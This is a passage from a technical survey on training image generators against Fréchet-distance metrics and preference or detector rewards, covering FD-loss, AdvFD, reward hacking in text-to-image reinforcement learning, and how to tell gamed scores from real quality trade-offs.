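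2. The program averages the features over the batch, and also averages their products φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ. Call these averages m and P.
3. It blends them into running averages, with β = 0.999:

$$\mu_t=\beta\mu_{t-1}+(1-\beta)m,\qquad M_t=\beta M_{t-1}+(1-\beta)P$$

4. It computes the covariance, Σ = M − μμᵀ, and then the Fréchet distance to the real images.
5. It treats the old averages as constants and adjusts the generator so that images like those in the new batch would lower the distance.

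With this β, the influence of a batch halves about every 690 steps. Another version keeps a queue of features from the most recent images, typically 50,000, and computes the mean and covariance from the whole queue.

The brightness example used earlier to explain FID also shows how a score for a whole set can guide changes to single images. Real images had a mean brightness of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and one generator had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. If the generator's set contains N images, the derivative of the distance with respect to the brightness x of one image is

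$$\frac{2}{N}\left[(\mu_g-\mu_r)+\left(1-\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_g}\right)(x-\mu_g)\right]=\frac{2}{N}(7-x)$$

To lower the distance, training darkens every image with a brightness below 7 and brightens every image above 7, which lowers the average and widens the spread. An image at 8 gets brighter, even though it is well above the real average, because the generated images as a whole vary too little.

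Other researchers have turned the same effect into a reward for each image. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) calculates how FID would change if images like the given one became slightly more common, so an image's reward can change with the rest of the set. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) bases its reward on leaving one image out of the FID calculation and keeps running averages of the statistics.

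### Averaging over six encoders

FID was already hard to interpret when FD-loss appeared. ImageNet's validation set, which consists of real photographs, has an FID of 1.68 against the training set. Many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower, which is better than the real photographs' score, even though people can still tell the generated images from real ones.

Yang and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the distance with several encoders. Raw distances are not comparable, since the validation photographs score 56.87 with one encoder and 0.04 with another. For an encoder φ, they divide the distance from the generated images G to the training set T by the distance from the validation photographs V to T:

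$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi(G)=\frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(G,T)}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(V,T)}$$

Real validation photographs score exactly 1. The main summary, FDr⁶, is the plain average of this ratio over six encoders:

- Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt-v2, which are both convolutional networks
- DINOv2, trained on images without labels
- MAE, trained to fill in missing parts of images
- SigLIP2 and CLIP, trained on images with text

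The six-encoder average can change the ranking of generators that were not trained on a Fréchet distance. Drift-L has a better FID than PixNerd-XL (1.43 against 2.10), but its average is more than twice as high (10.51 against 5.01).

Encoders with large ratios dominate the average. For pMF-B, the generator used in most of the experiments below, SigLIP2 and CLIP account for two thirds of the starting value.

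### Training on one encoder and scoring with others

pMF-B is a small generator that makes an ImageNet picture in a single pass through its network. Yang and colleagues trained copies of it on the Fréchet distance from different encoders, for the same length of time. None of the copies trained on CLIP.

| Encoders in the loss | FID | FDr with CLIP | Six-encoder average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pMF-B) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
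| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2 and Inception | 0.89 | 13.75 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on the Fréchet distance computed with Inception brought FID to less than half the value for real photographs. The distances for the other five encoders also fell, and Yang and colleagues thought the pictures looked better than the original generator's. By these measures, the training modestly improved the generator.

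However, the copy with the best FID did not make the best pictures. The researchers judged that objects in the published samples were better formed in the copies trained on newer encoders such as SigLIP2, even though those copies had much worse FIDs. This judgement did not come from a survey.

The SigLIP2 copy is the most striking case, since its FID more than doubled while its six-encoder average fell by more than half. Part of that fall was inevitable because SigLIP2 is one of the six, but the average over the other five still fell from 10.2 to 6.3. However, the ratios for both convolutional encoders rose, so either the pictures had faults that only those encoders detect, or those encoders were penalising differences that do not matter.

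Adding Inception to the loss brought FID down to 0.89 and left the six-encoder average almost unchanged, so this generator can score well on both. There may be a trade-off, since the CLIP ratio rose from 10.84 to 13.75.

Some of the gain from training on Inception seems to come from greater variety. Precision estimates the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall estimates how much of the variety in real images a generator covers. In a longer training run on Inception, pMF-B's precision fell from 0.81 to 0.76 and its recall rose from 0.52 to 0.67. Real validation photographs score 0.75 for precision and 0.66 for recall. But these scores usually rely on ImageNet classifiers too, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues warned.

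The number of images used to compute the statistics also matters. When Yang and colleagues used only the current batch, training made pMF-B worse, with an FID of 3.84. A queue of 50,000 images gave an FID of 0.89. With a queue of 500,000, many features came from outdated versions of the generator. FID still improved to 1.22, but the six-encoder average worsened from 13.70 to 17.67, so a developer who looked only at FID would have considered the run a success.

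Mathiasen and Hvilshøj obtained large gains in 2020 from batches of only 128 images. Their generators started with much worse FIDs and most still had a discriminator, so a rough estimate of the gradient was probably good enough.

### What people preferred

Yang and colleagues also collected 2,929 votes from 17 people. For each vote, a person saw two grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet category and chose the grid with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. For comparisons before and after training, both grids started from the same random noise.

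All the trained generators in this study used SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together, a combination called SIM. Voters preferred them to the originals in all three generator families tested. This is good evidence that training on Fréchet distances can make images look better to people.

Voters still preferred real photographs to the best generator, pMF-H. Its FID is 0.77, and its ratios for Inception, ConvNeXt and MAE are all below 0.6, so its images are closer to the training set than real photographs are on three of the six encoders. Its average across all six is 1.89, which is consistent with the voters' preference for real photographs.

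The study included no generator trained on Inception alone, so it cannot show whether people would find such a generator better or worse than the original.

### When the six-encoder average got worse

JiT is a family of generators that normally remove noise from an image over 50 steps, using 200 passes through the network in total. Yang and colleagues used FD-loss to make JiT produce an image in one pass. For JiT-B, the smallest version, training on Inception features lowered FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but raised the six-encoder average from 15.65 to 22.48.

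The comparison behind this apparent metric gaming is unequal, because the original scores come from images made with 200 passes and the new ones from images made with one. Before FD-loss training, JiT's one-pass images are useless. Those from the larger JiT-L have an FID of 292 and a six-encoder average of 215, which training on Inception cut to 0.77 and 12.86. Some of the rise for JiT-B may therefore come from using fewer passes.

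A fairer comparison is between two versions of JiT-B that both use one pass. The version trained on SIM has an FID of 1.00 and a six-encoder average of 5.53. The version trained on Inception has a better FID, but its six-encoder average is four times worse.

That average favours the SIM version, which trained on three of the six encoders. For JiT-L, Yang and colleagues give the ratio for each encoder separately. Averaging only the ratios for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which neither version trained on, gives 11.7 after training on Inception and 5.2 after training on SIM. The reduction to one pass cannot explain this difference.

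The original 200-pass JiT-L scores 11.8 on the same three encoders, almost the same as the version trained on Inception. That training worsened the MAE ratio from 8.1 to 15.3 and the SigLIP2 ratio from 19.4 to 26.2. The six-encoder average also rose for the largest JiT, but it fell for all six generators designed for one pass from the start.

### Fréchet hacking

In *AdvFD* (August 2026), Gao, Zhou and colleagues gave the name "Fréchet hacking" to training that keeps lowering the chosen Fréchet distance while the images, or their distances under other encoders, stop improving or get worse. They demonstrated the weakness by leaving pMF-B unchanged and learning a single noise pattern to add to every image it made, with the sole aim of lowering FID.

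The pattern left clearly visible fine-grained artefacts, yet FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. Each image was otherwise unchanged, so the lower FID cannot reflect better images. A fixed pattern can shift the average features of the whole set, and this one presumably shifted them towards the average for real images.

The noise pattern shows that an exploitable direction exists, but not that a generator would find it in training. To test whether one would, Gao, Zhou and colleagues followed JiT-B as it trained on Inception. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% and the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. The generator used one pass per image throughout, so the change in the number of passes does not affect this result. The result covers only one generator and one outside encoder, with no human ratings.

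In a deliberate stress test, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B at 100 times the usual learning rate on scores derived from Inception. These included the Inception score, which rises when the encoder assigns each image to one category with high probability and the set covers many categories. The Inception score reached 660, against 232 for real photographs, and FID improved from the original 3.31 to 2.09. But the pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and the six-encoder average rose to 50.66.

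### An encoder that changes during training

A generator can exploit a fixed encoder because its blind directions never move. AdvFD, the method that Gao, Zhou and colleagues propose, adds an encoder that keeps learning. It starts as a copy of Inception, and training alternates between two kinds of update:

- The generator changes to lower the Fréchet distances for SigLIP2, MAE and the ordinary Inception, plus a weighted distance for the learning encoder.
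- The learning encoder changes to raise its own distance between real and generated images, so that its features reflect whatever differences remain.

Without a constraint, the learning encoder could raise the Fréchet distance by scaling up its features, without finding any differences between real and generated images. Multiplying all the features by c multiplies the distance by c². In the brightness example, the distance is 2. Doubling every value gives real images a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and generated images a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2. This raises the distance to 4 + 4 = 8, though the images are unchanged.

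AdvFD prevents this by whitening the features ψ(x) with the mean and covariance of the real images:

$$\bar\psi(x)=(\psi(x)-\mu_r)\,(\Sigma_r+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}$$

I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. After whitening, real features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 in every direction. In the brightness example, the generated images then have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 whether or not the values were doubled first.

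Whitening was essential for JiT-B. The table compares versions by FID, the six-encoder average, and the average over ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, three encoders that were not used in training.

| Training of JiT-B | FID | Six encoders | Three unused encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss with SIM | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| FD-loss with SIM, trained for longer | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| AdvFD with the extra encoder frozen | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
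| AdvFD without whitening | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

AdvFD takes more computing time per step, but it did better than a longer FD-loss run that took the same total time. That run's FID rose even though Inception was part of the loss, which suggests unstable training rather than metric gaming, because gaming would have kept FID falling. The frozen version shows that adding another copy of Inception does not help unless the copy keeps learning.

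Gao, Zhou and colleagues also tried adding a conventional discriminator that judges small patches of each image. FID improved to 0.90, but the average over the three unused encoders worsened slightly to 8.90. This seems to count against the idea from 2020 that a discriminator supplies what FID lacks. However, the three encoders may be poor at detecting the local artefacts that such a discriminator removes.

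AdvFD produced large gains for the JiT generators and small ones for pMF. For pMF-H, the average over the unused encoders fell only from 2.69 to 2.50. The results also depend on the learning encoder's weight. For JiT-B, doubling the best weight raised the six-encoder average back to 5.46, almost the same as without the learning encoder. The evidence consists of Fréchet distances and sample pictures, so whether people would prefer the results remains untested.

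### Whether FID is a good training objective

A Fréchet distance has a clear advantage over single-image scores as a training objective because it penalises a lack of variety. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) compared the two approaches. Training on a single-image reward raised FID from 8.30 to 34.26, as variety collapsed and strange rainbow patterns appeared. Training on FID lowered it to 5.77 and visibly reduced distorted shapes and garbled lettering. The lower FID alone is weak evidence of improvement because FID was the reward, but the visible repairs are better evidence. The same caution applies to the much lower FIDs reported in *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (2026), which extends FD-loss to generators that build an image piece by piece.

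In *Fréchet Distance Loss on Speech Representations for Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026) used encoders from speech recognition to match the statistics of generated speech to those of good recordings. The word error rate fell from 2.23% to 1.41%, but they found no reliable preference among human listeners. Evaluators usually measure word errors with a speech recogniser, so that score may be close to what the training optimised.

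The strongest evidence against FID as a training objective comes from deliberate attempts to exploit it, using the noise pattern and the extreme learning rate. In more ordinary training, only the JiT generators show evidence of harm, and that evidence comes from other encoders rather than human judgments. Training pMF on Inception alone improved its scores on every encoder in the set, though less than training on several encoders did.

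FID loses most of its value as a measure once generators are trained to optimise it. Yang and colleagues trained nine generators of different designs and sizes on Inception alone. All nine finished with an FID between 0.72 and 0.79, but their six-encoder averages ranged from 4.86 to 22.48. The six-encoder average could also lose its value if developers start training on all six encoders, and the SIM generators are already trained on three.

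## Image generators trained on preference and detector scores

Scores that grade one image at a time are simpler to train on than a Fréchet distance, because a generator can learn from them with a few images per prompt.

### How a generator learns from a score

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that developers first applied to language models. A training step has four parts:

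1. The generator makes a group of images from one prompt, often 8 to 24 of them.
2. A scoring program gives each image i a reward, rᵢ.
3. The training program turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

4. It adjusts the generator so that images with positive advantages become more likely and images with negative advantages less likely. A cap limits how much one step can change.

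Suppose four images get rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce the first image and less likely to produce the last.

FD-loss needs the gradient of its score, but GRPO needs only the score's value. A GRPO reward can therefore come from a set of rules or any program that returns a score. Developers often subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence between the trained generator and the original.

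### What the rewards measure

The second version of the Human Preference Score (HPSv2), a preference model like PickScore, is a CLIP network trained further on human choices. *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, a 2026 paper on keeping generators varied, reports that HPSv2 was trained on about 434,000 images, paired by prompt, with one annotator judging each pair. ImageReward serves a similar purpose but uses a different pair of encoders. When Ba and colleagues tested several scores on two datasets of human choices, HPS predicted the choice 72.9% of the time and the CLIP score 60.3%.

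An aesthetic score is based on the image alone, not the prompt, so an attractive image of the wrong subject isn't penalised. The commonly used scorer adds a small network to CLIP's image encoder and rates images from 1 to 10, as *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) explains.

Detectors and text readers check narrower facts, as do GenEval and the rule for legible writing. Grounding DINO is a detector that finds objects named in a phrase. Text readers use optical character recognition (OCR), which also turns scanned pages into text.

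### One generator under four rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Janus-Pro-1B, an image generator with about a billion parameters. They trained one copy on HPS, one on Grounding DINO, one on both, and one on a vision-language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and they tracked eight scores throughout.

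Each reward mainly raised scores of its own kind. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but clearly lowered the scores for correct objects and for matching the prompt. Training on the detector or the alignment judge raised the training reward but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and the image quality score DeQA. Three broader scores, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise steadily under any reward. In the HPS run, the scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps.

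The copy trained on both HPS and Grounding DINO improved more steadily and moderately. The second reward helped only partly, since the copy still produced the over-saturated colours typical of HPS training.

The rewards also led to other visible changes. The copies trained on the detector or the alignment judge made simpler scenes with the requested objects in the middle, which presumably made the objects easier to recognise. Images from all four copies had structural faults, such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body that merged into a bear's head.

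### Artefacts that the rewards miss

To find out why training left these faults in place, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with artefacts, and checked which image in each pair scored higher. In the accuracy column, a tie counts as half correct.

| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
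| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Alignment judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Guessing would give between about 43% and 57% in 95% of such tests, so HPS and DeQA did no better than guessing. HPS predicts human choices fairly well in general, as the 72.9% found by Ba and colleagues indicates, but its errors are concentrated where training can exploit them.

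The detector and the alignment judge usually gave both images the same score, because a chair with a twisted leg still counts as a chair. Used as rewards, they would mostly fail to penalise artefacts. The aesthetic score favoured the flawed image in 58% of pairs, so training on it could make artefacts more common if these pairs resemble the images that a generator produces in training.

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to fill this gap. It uses an existing vision-language model, prompted with a question about whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts, and the score is the probability the model gives to "no". A program repeatedly revised the question's wording in response to the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled images. Hong and colleagues do not state whether those images were separate from the 202 test pairs. If they overlapped, the 80% is probably too high.

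### Did the images get worse?

The falling scores suggest that training damaged the generator, but another test makes this less clear. In the WISE benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o grades images for realism, beauty and consistency with the prompt. Hong and colleagues ran it on the trained copies of Janus-Pro-1B and on copies of the larger Janus-Pro-7B.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|
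| None | 0.3550 | 0.5470 |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.4745 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.4100 | 0.5170 |
| Alignment judge | 0.4750 | 0.5800 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.4805 | 0.5697 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.5760 | 0.6605 |

For the small generator, all four original set-ups raised realism and the grades for beauty and consistency. By these measures, the HPS-trained copy was better than the untuned one despite its garish colours, so it does not meet the reference-policy definition of reward hacking, which requires a result worse than the starting point.

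The larger generator's results better support the claim of degradation. HPS training lowered its realism from 0.5470 to 0.4745 and its consistency from 0.4340 to 0.4160, while beauty rose from 0.5528 to 0.6530. The two generators may have responded differently because the small one started with so many faults that almost any sensible reward improved it, while the larger one had less to gain and sooner reached the point where a higher score no longer meant better images. Results from only two generators cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

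GPT-4o may also grade artefacts too leniently. On EvalAlign, which uses a different model to grade how faithfully an image matches reality, HPS training slightly lowered the score at both sizes, from 0.7642 to 0.7569 and from 0.8694 to 0.8538. These drops are too small to outweigh the gain in realism on WISE.

Each reward neglected some properties of the image, and none of the original rewards reduced artefacts. ArtifactReward's score did not rise meaningfully in any of those runs, so the faults persisted. This evidence does not establish that training caused the faults or degraded the images in general.

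Adding ArtifactReward to HPS training further raised realism for both generator sizes. It also lowered the small generator's beauty grade from 0.6115 to 0.5470, a drop Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. The graders on WISE and EvalAlign were not used in training, so the realism gain is more than a higher ArtifactReward score. But those graders and ArtifactReward are all vision-language models, so they may miss some of the same faults.

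### Small score gaps with large effects

Preference scores for images from the same prompt are often close together. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO then learns from nearly meaningless differences.

In the four-image example above, rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 gave advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 0.281, 0.280, 0.280 and 0.279 give the same advantages, because the gaps between rewards and their standard deviation are both 400 times smaller. A gap of 0.001 moves the generator as strongly as a gap of 0.4. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage. If the small gap reflects a slight bias towards bright colours, every training step makes the colours a little brighter.

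They observed the result in FLUX.1-dev, a widely used image generator. When they trained it on HPSv2, the score kept rising, but the images became severely over-saturated at around step 160. Training on UnifiedReward made the images unnaturally dark, but this happened later. HPSv2's scores were also more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, which fits the explanation.

The proposed remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces each image's score with a win rate. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group, and an image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. With groups of eight, computing rewards took 7 seconds per step, up from 3. The trained generator kept its original style and scored 69.46 on UniGenBench, a test of how well images follow detailed prompts, compared with 63.62 after ordinary training on UnifiedReward.

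Pref-GRPO also uses a different reward model, which could explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a control that kept UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates. The drift towards darker images largely disappeared, but the UniGenBench score rose only to 64.32. Changing the form of the reward seems to have prevented most of the visible damage, while the new reward model explains most of the improvement in prompt following.

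The control also complicates the explanation, because ranking still amplifies small gaps. An image that leads by 0.001 still wins the comparison outright, and the program still divides by the standard deviation. Ranking does remove the benefit of a large lead. In a group of eight, an image far ahead of seven nearly equal ones has an advantage of about 2.6 under ordinary scoring but only about 1.5 under ranking. Ranking may help mainly because it gives less weight to the occasional extreme image, where a learned score is least reliable.

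### Legible text at the expense of the picture

He and colleagues tested a more direct remedy for amplification, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps with a text reader as the reward. In the table, variety is the average difference between images from the same prompt.

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Variety |
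|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| Text reader | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.61 | 18.15 |
| Text reader, no division | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.68 | 19.37 |
| Text reader, no division, KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.90 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.92 | 21.60 |

Ordinary training produced legible words in noisy images with blurred backgrounds. Leaving out the division recovered only a little of the lost image quality, so amplification cannot be the main cause of the loss here. Amplification may matter more for HPSv2, whose scores are closer together than a text reader's.

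A simpler cause is that a text reader scores only the text. *GDRO* (2026), which proposes another training method, reports that under such a reward letters grew larger, bolder and straighter while requested details of the scene disappeared. In human comparisons reported in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a version of Stable Diffusion 3 trained on a text reader's scores lost to the original on both beauty and image quality.

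Wang and Pang (2026) report a more extreme case in *DiffusionRVGE*. Their generator reached a text accuracy of 0.98 in 120 updates, often by replacing the requested scene with large letters on a flat background. Its GenEval score was 0.15, compared with 0.63 for the original generator, and its ImageReward was −0.93, compared with 0.85.

Much of that difference arises because the original used guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the prompt's influence, and the trained generator did not. Without guidance, the original scores only 0.24 on GenEval and −0.58 on ImageReward, according to *DiffusionNFT* (2025). Training still lowered both scores, but by far less than the first comparison suggests. *DiffusionNFT* also made a fairer comparison by restoring guidance before scoring its own text-trained generator on other metrics. That generator scored 0.37 on ImageReward, still well below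 the guided original's 0.85.

*DualHeads* (2026) raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 while improving every quality and preference score it measured. Two other methods in its comparison reached 0.97 but lost image quality, so the last few points of accuracy may be the hardest to gain without that loss.

### Changes to the training

The KL penalty is the oldest remedy, but its strength is hard to choose. *ROCM* (2025) varied the strength and compared a reward model's predictions with human preferences. The two nearly matched under a strong penalty. As the penalty weakened, the predictions kept rising, but human preference peaked and then declined. In the experiment by He and colleagues, a penalty on every image preserved quality but limited text accuracy to 0.86.

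The paper's own method, GARDO, applies the penalty to only about 10% of images. These are images that rank much higher on the training reward than on ImageReward and an aesthetic score, since such a gap suggests that the training reward is wrong. GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the generator, and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. ImageReward's recovery in the table is weak evidence for the method, because GARDO used that score during training. HPSv3 also recovered, and GARDO did not use it in training.

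Wang and Pang combined the text reader with a minimum standard on three quality scores. Text accuracy was still 0.97, and ImageReward, which was not among the three, rose to 0.87. However, a study by He and colleagues found that training on a weighted sum of text accuracy, ImageReward and an aesthetic score improved the text much more slowly than training on the text reader alone.

A better reward model also helps. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports two training runs that differed only in the reward model, and people preferred the images from the run with the newer reward model in 77.5% of comparisons. Sometimes developers can block a particular loophole. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025), a generator that writes drawings as code learned to print the prompt inside the picture, which raised its CLIP-based reward, so the developers removed text elements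 from the code before scoring.

### Which readings exposed each failure

No single companion metric caught every failure. The table sets out which readings changed for the worse and which gave no warning.

| Failure | Readings that gave no warning | Readings that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-saturation after training on HPSv2 (Wang and colleagues) | PickScore, ImageReward, aesthetic score | UniGenBench, GenEval, inspection of images |
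| Dark images after training on UnifiedReward (Wang and colleagues) | All five scores in the row above | Inspection of images |
| Noisy images after training on GenEval (He and colleagues) | CLIP score, text accuracy | HPSv3, variety, inspection of images |
| Lost quality after training on a text reader (He and colleagues) | Text accuracy | HPSv3, ImageReward, GenEval |
| Persistent artefacts under four rewards (Hong and colleagues) | HPS, Grounding DINO, alignment judge | ArtifactReward, inspection of images |

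The over-saturated images show that one preference score can be a poor check on another. Wang and colleagues had set aside PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score as independent measures of quality, but all three rose after training on HPSv2, with PickScore going from 22.42 to 22.62. Scores on the prompt-following tests fell, from 61.30 to 58.77 on UniGenBench and from 62.92 to 59.31 on GenEval. These drops indicated a problem, but the tests do not measure colour, so they could not identify the over-saturation.

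Preference models may miss the same faults because they have similar origins. HPSv2 and PickScore, for example, start from the same large CLIP network. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of image editing, found that a generator trained on HPSv2's choices scored unusually high on other public reward models, and suggested that those models share biases with HPSv2.

The dark images are harder to catch with automatic scores. After the generator was trained on UnifiedReward, its UniGenBench score rose from 61.30 to 63.62 and its GenEval score from 62.92 to 67.28, and its preference scores rose too. The generator probably did follow prompts better, but its pictures were also too dark.

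After training on GenEval, by contrast, the clearest warning sign was a drop in a preference score. In He et al.'s experiments, HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73 and variety from 21.84 to 15.6, while the CLIP score rose slightly from 28.2 to 28.4. HPSv3 was useful here because it measures something very different from what GenEval's rules check.

Human raters can distinguish between generators with similar training scores. Mao and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3 that both reached a text accuracy of 0.91. One had trained on the text reader alone, and the other also on similarity to good reference images. Raters preferred the second version's images for beauty in 85.3% of comparisons. In *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026), people preferred the image quality of the generator with the slightly lower reward in 69% of comparisons over 360 samples.

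## Telling a gamed score from a real trade-off

Suppose a new program for enlarging small photographs beats its rivals on a custom score for realistic texture, but its PSNR is 2 dB lower than theirs. A critic might say that its developers gamed the texture score. That charge needs three premises:

- PSNR tracks fidelity to the original photographs among programs of this quality.
- The loss of 2 dB is larger than measurement noise, and larger than the loss that the task forces on any program with realistic texture.
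- The gain in the texture score does not come from a real property that PSNR penalises.

Blurring can raise an image's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), so a lower PSNR may only mean that a new upscaling program blurs less. No program can recover every blade of grass from a small photograph, so one that draws sharp grass will misplace some blades and score lower, even though users may prefer the result.

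The accusation works the same way when the standard metric is FID or Chamfer distance. For example, training on SigLIP2 features worsened FID but improved the average over the other five encoders, so FID may have been the misleading score.

### Whether the standard metric tracks fidelity

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested FID against what was then the largest human study of image generators. The study covered 41 generators trained on four datasets: CIFAR10 (tiny pictures of animals and vehicles), ImageNet, faces and bedrooms. Each participant saw images from one generator mixed with real images from its training data, and judged them one at a time as real or fake. Participants practised on 40 images, then judged 200 test images, half of them real, and learned the correct answer after every guess. At least 25 people judged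 each generator, and in total 1,036 people gave more than 207,000 answers.

The human error rate is the share of wrong answers, and a rate of 50% would mean that people could not tell generated images from real ones. On ImageNet it ranged from 15% for StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, to 33% for a version of DiT, a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise over many steps. Diffusion models had the highest human error rates on every dataset except faces, where they did about as well as GANs, yet they often ranked below GANs on FID.

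FID also penalises a lack of variety, which people cannot see when they judge single images, so the diffusion models might have deserved their worse FIDs. Stein and colleagues checked this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains. Within each ImageNet category, most diffusion models came much closer than GigaGAN to the variety of real photographs, but GigaGAN had the better FID. The researchers also tested whether people mistake unusual photographs for fakes, which would count against generators with varied output, and found no such tendency on ImageNet or faces.

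Stein and colleagues' design may exaggerate FID's failure because they used the version and settings with the lowest FID for each generator. Generators already tuned on a metric tend to differ less on it, which weakens its correlation with quality.

Stein and colleagues blamed Inception rather than the Fréchet formula and recommended DINOv2 features instead. Later work supports only part of that advice. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (Ristori, Bindini and colleagues, 2026) compared several metrics with the same human error rates. In the table, a good metric has a correlation near −1, because better generators should get lower scores and fool people more often.

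| Images | Generators | FID | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 | CMMD | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 13 | −0.96 | −0.98 | −0.96 | −0.77 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 0.37 | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| Bedrooms | 7 | −0.15 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.96 |
| Faces | 9 | −0.61 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.90 |

Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, a distance between CLIP features, as a replacement for FID. To compute their score, SAS, Ristori and colleagues train a classifier to separate real images from one generator's images, then combine its accuracy with a measure of how strongly individual pixels influenced its decisions.

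FID's correlation with fidelity on ImageNet has the wrong sign, although with only 11 generators it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. DINOv2 does much better than Inception on ImageNet and bedrooms, but no better on faces, where neither correlation is significant with nine generators. Evidence that a metric tracks fidelity for one kind of image therefore may not carry over to another.

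Changing the encoder has limits. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) suggests that networks trained for recognition learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness that people notice, and that CLIP and DINO share this weakness with Inception. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) argues that a generator trained on a single encoder, however good that encoder is, can score well under it while its images remain visibly fake.

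Human raters can also miss a loss of usefulness. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) compared real and synthetic satellite images. The synthetic images had a much worse FID (16.85 against 2.09), but people rated them almost as realistic as the real ones (3.43 against 3.54). However, they were slightly less useful for training. A program that learned to map land cover from them scored 73.2% on real images, while one trained on real images scored 76.5%.

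### How much of the loss is noise

Small differences in FID can come from how evaluators prepare the images. Stein and colleagues found that using a different filter to shrink face photographs raised one GAN's FID by 1.0. The satellite study also measured FID between real training images and real test images. FID was 2.09 for one collection and 0.36 for another eleven times as large, and the researchers attribute part of this gap to size.

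An FID that is one point worse in one paper than in another is weak evidence of damage. An evaluator should recompute both values with the same code, image preparation and number of images. The spread of FIDs over several random samples then shows how large a difference chance could produce.

### The loss that the task forces

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that some losses are unavoidable when a program restores a damaged or incomplete image. They distinguish distortion, the average difference between the restored image and the original, from perceptual quality, which depends on how hard it is to tell restored images from real ones. PSNR and SSIM measure distortion, while a real-or-fake study like the one by Stein and colleagues measures perceptual quality.

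The two conflict even when the "image" is a single number. Suppose the true value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input doesn't show which.

- A program that always guesses 0 is off by 1 every time, so its squared error is 1, the lowest possible. But the truth is never 0, so an observer can identify every guess as fake.
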